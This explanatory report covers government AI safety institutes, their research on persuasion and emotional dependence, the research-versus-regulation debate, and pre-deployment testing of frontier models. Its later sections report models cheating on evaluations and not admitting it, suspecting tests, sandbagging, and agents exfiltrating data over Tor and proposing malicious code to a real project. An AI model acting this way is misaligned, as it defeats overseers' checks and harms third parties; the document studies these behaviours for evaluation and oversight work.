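Political persuasion is a hard case for any security remit because both hostile states and ordinary political parties can use it. Researchers from UK AISI and several universities studied it in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, a period in which the institute changed its name. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the results. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults online and had each talk to one of 19 AI models about politics.

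Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers instructed the model to argue for one of 707 positions, balanced between left and right. A control group had no such conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. The average effect across conditions was 9.4 points.

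The researchers then asked what made a model more persuasive. The table uses the baselines from the later version of the paper by Hackenburg and colleagues.

| Change | Extra effect, in points | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
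| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

AI was persuasive when it made a large number of factual claims. Tailoring the message to each voter, which many people had feared, added very little. Picking the best of at least twelve candidate replies made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o (second row). This result has the most worrying implication for policy, because developers' safeguards on the largest models would not stop someone from doing this at home.

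The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. An automated checker, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the estimated effect rose to 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model may run out of solid facts as it makes more claims.

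Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later, which is a lot for a nine-minute chat. But participants were paid, and few people may choose to argue with a chatbot about topics such as rail fares outside a survey. The researchers said this was perhaps the main limitation of their findings. AISI found little evidence at the time of large-scale use of such systems for malicious persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which compared AI with lay people and champion debaters, cites more recent reports of political campaigns and covert influence operations using AI to hold conversations with voters.

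The same experiment would be difficult to justify under the American task list, which mentions "malign foreign influence" but only from adversaries' systems. About half of the models in the British study were Chinese, but the most persuasive ones were American. The British ban on work about freedom of speech evidently did not prevent the study, probably because measuring how a model persuades people does not restrict what anyone may say.

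### Dependence, discrimination and loss of control

Emotional dependence has even less to do with security, because the user is willing and the company may mean no harm. The AI Security Institute nevertheless made it a priority area, partly because dependent users may be easier to manipulate. In a survey of 2,028 people, the institute found that a third had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction. Nearly 10% did so weekly and 4% daily, according to eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025), although the survey question was much broader than therapy. When the companion app CharacterAI broke down, the institute saw a jump in negative posts on a forum for the app's users, some of whom described symptoms of withdrawal.

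Experiments that follow people over time are stronger evidence than forum posts. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen described institute studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less, and got no lasting psychological or social benefit from emotional conversations. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and Maes (2026) reviewed a study run with OpenAI in which people discussed personal matters with an AI for five minutes a day. After 28 days, their preference for seeking support from people had fallen by 10.3% and their preference for AI had risen by 11.6%. None of CAISSI's six tasks covers this kind of harm.

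Discrimination is outside both remits, although it is among the easiest AI harms to demonstrate. A researcher can submit two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results. Discrimination fails the American test because it does not threaten national security. The centre has offered recruits work on measuring bias, but that work concerned political bias in foreign models.

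Loss of human control gets more attention from these bodies than one might expect for a risk that involves no attacker. Britain's institute continued to work on it after the renaming, and the trade association techUK (2025) described a benchmark for detecting whether models can copy themselves and work on keeping AI systems under meaningful human control. The American list refers to "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems, but according to NIST, CAISI has also written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. Cheating can make the results of any other test unreliable, so even a body with a narrow remit has reason to study it.

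### Who looks after the rest?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the social effects of data and AI, objected to the exclusion of bias as soon as the government announced it. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, said he was "deeply concerned" and that it was unclear whether ministers still had a plan for harms they had promised to tackle, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He also noted that the International AI Safety Report treats bias and discrimination as well-established harms, UKAuthority reported. Kyle had cited the report only for its warnings about the future.

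Other critics objected to the institute's new direction. AI Now, a research institute often critical of the technology industry, saw the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a turn towards military uses of frontier AI, which has its own security weaknesses. In the United States, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about an airplane's pilot and ignoring the airplane. That criticism applies more to the American task list than to British practice, since UK AISI continued its work on the models themselves.

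Defenders of a narrow remit reply that other bodies already deal with everyday harms. An employer that discriminates breaks British equality law whether a manager or a program made the decision, and the Information Commissioner's Office can act when a company misuses personal data. Defenders also argue that a body with about a hundred technical staff, or with $10 million a year, cannot study everything, so it should do what nobody else can, such as tests that depend on secret knowledge of weapons. Universities and charities can test a public chatbot for racial bias without help from the state.

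The practical argument for excluding discrimination is strong, but applied consistently it would also exclude work that both governments want. University researchers can and often do study persuasion and companionship, although few could afford a study with 77,000 participants. Bank analysts can track Z.ai's market value. If the aim is to stay focused, CAISI's work on international competition is a more obvious thing to cut than a modest programme on bias would be.

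The claim that others are responsible for bias is weaker. Regulators usually act on a particular decision after it has harmed someone, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved. A flaw in one widely used model can affect thousands of employers, and a regulator that looks at employers one by one may miss the common cause. Neither the Fairness Innovation Challenge nor the assurance work in Kyle's letter made any official responsible for testing frontier models for bias.

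## Why technical research comes first: the argument and its objections

Whatever risks a government assigns to its technical safety body, it usually wants the body to study them before anyone writes binding rules. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found that the early institutes emphasised research, especially in Britain and the United States. The case for this approach runs through several official documents. Put together, it has five premises and a conclusion:

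1. Sound rules need reliable measurement.
2. The science of measuring AI risk is immature.
3. Developers hold most of the knowledge about their models and have an interest in what tests show.
4. A state therefore needs experts of its own.
5. Such experts join for research and access to models, and would not come for paperwork.
6. So a state should build research capacity before it makes binding rules, or alongside them.

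"Before" and "alongside" are very different policies, and much of the disagreement is about which of them the premises support.

### Rules and measurement

DSIT wrote in the British institute's founding paper that governments could regulate AI effectively only "if they understand the technology better than they do today". Suppose a law banned the release of any model that gives substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Officials would need a test that separates substantial help from what a person could learn from a textbook. A weak test would let dangerous models through, and one that counted every correct answer about biology as help would lead officials to ban useful models. Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, warned in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation" when a technology moves this fast.

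The need for measurement is a good reason to delay rules that set a threshold of danger, but many rules don't depend on how dangerous a model is. A legislature can require developers to report serious incidents, secure their weights or let outsiders test a model before release. These duties produce evidence, so there is little reason to wait for evidence before imposing them. DSIT itself suggested a process for companies to disclose information about their systems to bodies responsible for public safety, and compared such arrangements to those in nuclear power and food safety, where disclosure is often a legal duty.

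Hardly anyone disputes that measurement is immature, and DSIT conceded as much when it founded the institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) drew on conversations with dozens of people who work on evaluations, and identified three problems:

- Developers can train a model on the test questions, or choose the tests that suit it.
- Small changes to a product can override its safety features, so a result for one version may not hold for the version that the public uses.
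- Safety depends on where and how people use a model, which a laboratory test mostly leaves out.

Later evidence supports this. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) stated that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that AI capabilities had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and added that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development.

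The Ada Lovelace Institute, however, took the same weakness in the tests as a reason to legislate. Outside testers could usually only send prompts to a model and could not inspect its training data, so the institute wanted a law compelling companies to hand over models, data and documents. If the science is immature partly because testers see too little, a government should compel access first instead of waiting for the science to improve.

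This criticism is now partly out of date. In May 2024, according to press reports cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute, three of the four main developers had failed to give the British institute the early access it had requested. The British institute now advertises early access to several frontier models as a benefit of working there, and it got this access without a law requiring it. But the arrangement is fragile. In autumn 2026 the White House asked developers to hold back new models from the institute, and access did not resume for 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

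### What companies know

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which preceded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), wanted a neutral third party to develop tests, warning that companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". Evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that the large companies prioritise tests of performance and of risks to their reputation, even where other risks matter more to society. Geoffrey Irving, who led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist, wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that most people at the labs mean well but face constant market pressure to put speed before caution. He was writing to attract recruits, but his account fits what the evaluators reported.

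Even the companies' knowledge has limits. Rishi Sunak, who met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2023, recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them" (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). A government that relied on these companies to understand AI would share the gaps in their knowledge, and their interests would influence what it learned.

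A government could instead pay independent specialists. The taskforce did some of this, working with the security firm Trail of Bits and with ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested whether models could copy themselves and survive without help. But a government without its own experts cannot tell whether a contractor's report is good. In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said "there's no one in the government who could get it right". When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join.

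The state needs experts, but a regulator can hire them too, as the EU AI Office has done. The argument for a research body therefore depends heavily on the premise that experts would join a research body but not a regulator.

### Why experts join, and how long they stay

The Frontier AI Taskforce measured its early progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 3 years in June 2023 to 50 years eleven weeks later, and then to 150 in the taskforce's second progress report. The measure is crude, since one veteran can add ten years, but the growth was real. *Director AISI*, a June 2026 job advert from the AI Security Institute, put the institute's staff at about 200, more than half of them technical.

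Pay helped, though it can't be the whole explanation. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the first adverts in 2023 offered £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. It also cited a 2018 report that OpenAI was paying researchers more than $1 million. A more recent advert, the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, gives the full pay scale.

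| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The allowance makes up 39% to 50% of the salary but does not count towards the pension. The government's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary, or about £21,600 a year at the top level. The top advertised salary has risen by only £10,000 since 2023, although the AI Security Institute offered in its *Research Director* advert to consider paying more for that post.

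The institute also had to hire faster than the civil service normally does. AI specialists expect to go from application to starting work in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission enforces the legal requirement for fair and open competition, but it can make exceptions. It piloted "class approvals" for the institute. These allowed a small number of appointments if the roles and the selection process met set conditions, including technical and behavioural interviews. After monitoring the results, the commission expanded the scheme and later offered it to other organisations. The institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts.

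Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than companies do. Its adverts offer plenty of computing power, freedom to publish, and "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". The taskforce had set out to give its researchers the same resources they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. When Irving asked what he would work on if others were already handling evaluations, someone replied "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with ideas. He then spent most of his time on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

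Irving's account does not quite support the premise, though. He described his job as "technical work motivated by policy", and he moved mainly because he thought governments could help companies coordinate on safety and he would have more impact in government than in a lab. The move was also a personal relief, because safety work inside a lab can speed up AI progress too. Someone with these motives might have even more influence at a regulator with powers over developers. His account shows that good researchers will take a pay cut for work that matters, but not that they would refuse to do it at a regulator. Comparing the institute's recruitment with that of the EU AI Office's safety unit would test the premise much better.

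Keeping people has been harder. Many appointments are temporary by design. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a 24-month approval for the institute's head of testing. Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, now lists Irving and Yarin Gal, the institute's first research director, as former staff. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, gave up her full-time role at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons but remains as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

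The American centre also offers research on frontier models, but its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Interesting work evidently wasn't enough to keep him in post. High turnover matters less for a research project than for a regulator, which may have to defend a decision in court years after making it. This gives some support to starting with research, but turnover also means that a government may lose its experts before it writes rules.

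### Medicines and aircraft

Critics of the whole argument point to industries in which rules helped to create the science. The US Congress required drug makers to submit evidence of safety in 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people. In 1962 it required well-controlled studies showing that a drug worked. Companies often had little commercial reason to pay for such studies before the law required them. The federal government began to license pilots and certify aircraft under a 1926 Act, when engineers still had much to learn about why aircraft failed.

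The Ada Lovelace Institute applied the medicines comparison to AI. Drug companies help choose the outcomes used to judge a drug in a trial, but the regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. The Institute argued that this power makes test methods develop in the public interest. It compared voluntary AI testing to testing drugs by standards set by the manufacturer alone. Whether the testing body itself should hold such a power is a separate question.

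The history is more mixed than that, because research bodies came first in both industries. Britain's Medical Research Council, which had no power over drug companies, published its trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis in 1948, fourteen years before Congress required controlled studies. The United States founded a research committee on aeronautics in 1915, eleven years before it began licensing pilots. Researchers supplied many of the methods that regulators later made whole industries use.

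AI also differs from drugs and aviation. A trial can measure whether a drug works for its stated use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. The Ada Lovelace Institute made this point to show how little a laboratory test proves, but the lack of a single use also makes an approval system harder to design. Aviation regulators learn from crashes, but nobody wants AI regulators to have to learn from an engineered pandemic. An effective regulator is also expensive. The institute put the usual cost of safety regulation at more than £100 million a year and suggested that industry might have to pay through fees.

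These differences weaken the case for copying drug approval, but not the case for the simpler rules that helped aviation, such as a duty to report accidents. The two histories better support doing research alongside regulation than before it. Research began first, but lawmakers acted long before the science was complete.

### Political choices as technical questions

In her foreword to the British founding paper, Michelle Donelan promised to move the debate "from the speculative and philosophical, further towards the scientific and empirical". But experiments cannot settle some of the important questions. An experiment might show that a model doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous procedure, but not how much risk of a disaster is worth accepting for faster medical research, or who should bear that risk. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in ITPro's *AI safety tests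 inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, "Governing AI is about more than just evaluating AI."

Deciding what to measure is political too. In 2024 IAPS recorded complaints that the institutes neglected national competitiveness, and others that they neglected fairness and bias. Since then the American centre has taken on competitiveness, and British ministers have told their institute not to work on bias. Neither government could have used an experiment to settle whether its choice was right. The choice may also be skewed by the state of the science, since bodies that use the best-developed tests will tend to study the risks those tests cover. The Ada Lovelace Institute found existing methods particularly poor at assessing how AI affects minorities.

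Elected politicians can also find it hard to question the experts. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the AI Security Institute. On 7 September it wrote to the institute's director that the request had still not been confirmed after almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The government was reorganising the institute's ministry that July, which may explain some of the delay, but a body that mainly gives advice should be able to find time for Parliament.

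Defenders reply that the institute only advises. Good measurement can also improve a political argument by narrowing the dispute over facts. DSIT also planned for some public involvement. Its examples of possible tools included platforms for the public to help train models and assess risks. The taskforce brought in the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs new ways of governing technology. But the institute's 2026 advert for a director did not include public participation among its research areas, which were cyber, chemical and biological risks, alignment, control and societal resilience.

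The reply is convincing when ministers take the evidence and then defend a decision in public, but less so when they only say that the evidence is incomplete. In that case they leave release decisions to the developers, which is a political choice, without having to argue for it.

### Research first or research only?

A government with a research-first policy does technical research to prepare for binding rules, which it eventually starts to write. A government with a research-only policy relies on knowledge and voluntary cooperation instead of rules. The two policies look the same in the early years, so critics worry that the first will turn into the second without anyone announcing it.

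Britain gives critics of the research-first approach reason to worry. In 2023 DSIT called understanding the technology "the first step", which would "then inform our regulatory framework". By May 2024, as the Ada Lovelace Institute noted, the government had accepted that it would eventually need legislation. The Labour government elected that July promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", and that the best practice it hoped to develop "could later inform formal technical standards". Each delay had a sensible reason, but no government has said what finding would be enough for it to legislate.

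Waiting is risky because laws are slow to pass. Leung told The Star that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond. If a law takes three years to pass, as the EU AI Act did, a government that starts drafting only once the measurements are ready will get its rules three years too late. The measurements may never be final, since each new kind of system needs new tests.

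The research is not to blame for this, because Parliament could have legislated at any time since 2023, and closing the institute would not have produced a law any sooner. Early rules can also leave gaps. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. A draft can become outdated quickly, but legislators can also correct it before passing it.

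The EU fits neither label exactly, because it has built expertise and made binding rules at the same time. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues contrasted European standards that feed into regulation with the lighter procedures of Japan and the United States. The Commission's power to fine developers has since sharpened that contrast.

The United States has moved towards research only. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, so for a time the country had both research and a modest rule. President Trump revoked the order, which left the centre with voluntary agreements.

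Britain's official position is that research should come before regulation, but its conduct so far is consistent with doing research only. That could change, because in September 2026 the prime minister committed the government to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) described the institute as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. The best practice the institute is now developing with companies could one day supply the technical content of a law, but the government has not yet committed to a date for one.

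## How a government tests a frontier model

Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it. Britain's institute had begun this work by February 2024, using access that developers granted voluntarily. Testers follow much the same steps whether they are concerned about hacking or biology. They choose a harm, write tasks that stand in for it, and help the model do as well as it can. They then run the tasks many times, score the results, compare them with what human experts can do, and report to the developer.

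### From a harm to a task

A body's remit largely decides which harms it prioritises, but it must also choose which models to test. Britain's AI Security Institute said in October 2024 that it had concentrated in its first year on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones.

A harm such as "cyberattack" is too broad to test, so testers start from a risk model, an account of who might cause the harm, which steps they would need to take, and where help from AI would make the most difference. They then turn some of those steps into tasks. For example, to find out whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own, they can check separately whether it can rent a computer, obtain its own weights and keep a program running. A model that fails an essential step probably can't complete the whole process alone, although a person could help it past that step.

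The simplest task is a question with a known answer. Testers can put hundreds of these to a model quickly, but a model that knows the theory of a laboratory technique may still be unable to help someone whose experiment has failed. Practical tasks more closely resemble the harmful activity, but they take longer to build. In cybersecurity, the traditional practical task is "capture the flag", a puzzle in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string of characters. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute began by adapting public puzzles of this kind and found them too simple and unrealistic, partly because they poorly represented the monitoring that real intruders face. The institute then started building cyber ranges, which are practice networks of connected computers.

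### Drawing out the model's full ability

Testers try to get a model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They may ask the developer to switch off the model's filters. They may also give the model the software a professional would use, and connect it to a program that returns the result of each action so that it can plan the next one. They also rewrite prompts that work badly. A determined attacker would do many of these things, so a test without them could seriously understate the danger.

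Test results also depend on the computing budget, which testers measure in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and usually cap. In 2026 AISI found that raising the cap changed how capable its agents appeared, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the field seemed to be progressing.

If testers keep adjusting their prompts during elicitation until a model solves a particular set of tasks, its score on those tasks will overstate what it can do on others. Testers usually address this by adjusting prompts on one set of tasks and measuring the model on another.

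The main limit on testing is often time. The institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber range from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI released the model days later. Attackers, by contrast, can experiment for as long as they have access to a model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers were getting far less time with models before release, while the cost of computing rose sharply.

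### Repeated runs, scores and comparisons with people

A model's behaviour varies from one attempt to the next, so a single run shows little. If a model solves a task in a share *p* of *n* independent runs, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves that share, is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points for 10 runs and 5 points for 100, if the runs are independent. They rarely are, because a model that solves one task tends to solve similar ones. AISI has published a statistical model called HiBayES that accounts for such groupings. It has also released a tool that saves computing time by repeating each test only until the estimate is precise enough.

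The average success rate can understate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, because the attacker needs only one success. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 10% of the time therefore has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. How much this matters depends on the harm, since failed attacks on a network may alert its owner, while failed attempts to get an answer out of a chatbot have almost no consequences for the attacker.

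A program can score a capture-the-flag task by checking the string the model submits, but it can't easily score a long plan for an experiment. Experts can mark such plans, but slowly, so testers often use a second AI model as the judge and compare some of its marks with those of experts. An AI judge may favour answers that are long or written in its own style. In 2025 AISI published a statistical method for assessing how reliable these judges are.

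A test score is of little use to a minister unless it is compared with human performance. One approach is to estimate how long each task takes human experts, then find the longest tasks a model can usually complete. By May 2026, that length had been doubling every few months on AISI's narrow set of cyber tasks, and the doubling had become faster. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on research on more than 30 systems, described AI as becoming competitive with human experts. However, matching an expert on a set task does not show that a model can match a skilled team with months to work. To assess misuse, it is often better to compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine.

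Finally, the testers tell the developer what they found, ideally early enough for it to fix a weak safeguard. They may publish the results later, as AISI did for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, about two weeks after the release.

### Inspect

Inspect is AISI's own testing software, released as open source in April 2024 so that anyone can use and change it. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a solver and a scorer. The solver puts each task to the model, using the prompts, tools and repeated exchanges the testers have chosen. The scorer checks the result against the right answer or has another model grade it. Testers can switch models and leave everything else unchanged, which makes the results easier to compare.

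The institute has added to Inspect. Inspect Evals is a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit sets up sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting other computers. Inspect Scout helps researchers search transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test. These can be very long when an agent has worked for hours.

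The UK AI Security Institute cannot compel anyone to cooperate, so publishing its testing software, Inspect, is useful. A developer who doubts a result can repeat a published test with the same settings, and a small institute in another country doesn't have to write its own system. However, using Inspect doesn't ensure that a task measures the right thing, and outsiders cannot repeat the most sensitive tasks if the UK institute withholds them.

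### Zero Energy, a practice network

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Around that time, the AI Security Institute acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and other features of well-protected networks. It then built harder ranges, and the hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure.

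Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but the designers planted none in this one, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network has three separate zones, for general business, management systems and research, according to the description of the institute's technical report in Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitors for malicious activity. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

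Each model started with a computer that could reach the network but had no login details for the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research zone, and it received no further guidance. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The table combines the figures from Zorz with those from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

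| OpenAI model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, so a test capped at a few million tokens would probably have recorded twelve failures. AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

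A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve runs may still fail sometimes. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score, so the result is good evidence for a rate of roughly 78% or higher. The equivalent figure for GPT-6 Astra is 76%, but that calculation excludes unfinished runs. If the model was stuck when those runs ended, the figure is too high.

The technical report spends a lot of space on caveats, most of which made the network easier to attack than a well-run real one:

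- Automated software protected the computers, but no security team or AI system responded to alarms.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well inside the simulation.
- The systems ran on security updates from before September 2026.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer computers.

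The router fault is probably the most important of these, because it removed an early part of the task. The institute had left this weakness by accident, as the owners of real networks often do, and had planted none on purpose. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old forgotten equipment, so it is hard to say how the result would apply to a large organisation, which may have better defences but also more ways in.

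In other ways, the test may have understated the danger. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could have improved the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. AISI still found the evidence strong enough to support OpenAI's view that both models had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber ability in the company's own scheme. In response, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that such models change their risks.

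Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." When two models solve a range every time, testers can use it to compare them only on speed and cost. AISI will need a harder range to measure how much the next model has improved.

### Models that cheat

A high score is misleading if the model reached the goal in a way the test was not meant to allow. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defined cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. Cyber tests require a model to attack something, so checking for cheating includes checking whether it attacked only what it was supposed to. Cheating in this sense does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive, because a model may have misunderstood the rules.

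The institute tested five models on capture-the-flag tasks, with 475 runs for each, and did not prompt any of them to cheat. A separate AI model, the monitor, read the record of each run and marked cheating attempts. The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used examples that people had identified by hand to estimate how many attempts it missed. Because it misses some, the reported cheating rates are minimum estimates. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rate for each model as a percentage, and the numbers of runs below are calculated from those percentages.

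| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 37 |

Even if the runs were independent, each rate would have a margin of error of two to three points, so the order of OpenAI's three models may be due to chance. The difference between the two companies, about 12.7% against 8.4%, is clearer. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and thought the details of training, including training to behave well, had a substantial effect. Common methods of cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system that was not the target, and probing the test software for the answer.

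Suppose a model makes 100 runs, solves 40 honestly and cheats in another 12, 6 of which produce the flag. An automatic scorer records 46%. If testers find the cheating and count all 12 runs as failures, the score falls to 40%, which may be too low because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had kept trying. Excluding the 12 runs gives 40 out of 88, or 45%, but this is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. The honest success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 52%.

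AISI has people read the transcripts of its published capability evaluations. To the best of its knowledge, no model has inflated those results by cheating, but it cannot rule out cheating that nobody caught. Testers also often lack the time to check transcripts before a release. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an American non-profit.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. According to NIST, the American centre had the same problem with AI agents and built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating.

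### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's suspicion that someone is testing it. Invented company names, unusually tidy files or an implausibly tempting chance to misbehave can all reveal a test. In April 2026, AISI reported putting an open-source agent in a sandbox and trying to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

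A model may behave well because it detects signs of a test, then behave differently in real use. This matters most when testers want to know what a model tends to do, such as whether it would sabotage safety research given the chance. Tests of ability have a similar problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

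Misbehaviour can also go unnoticed. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in pre-deployment tests since May 2026, many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

Because a model may behave well when it suspects a test, a clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one. Suppose, for illustration, that testers think there is a 20% chance that a model would sabotage its operators' work. If their test catches 90% of such models, a clean result lowers the probability to about 2%. If it catches only 30% because the models usually behave well when they suspect a test, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 15%. A bad result is still informative at that 30% catch rate. If 1% of harmless models would also fail the test, a failure raises the probability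 from 20% to 88%.

Bad results can mislead too, though less often. A model might misbehave only because it treats the scenario as fictional. AISI faced that uncertainty in the summer of 2026, when agents it was testing acted against real people.

### The incident disclosed in August 2026

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real software project. They had stopped all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI disclosed the incident in August in its *Incident Report* (2026).

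The test had compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and the institute had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the task, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI stressed that the overwhelming majority of runs went as intended, but Mythos 5 acted outside the task in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

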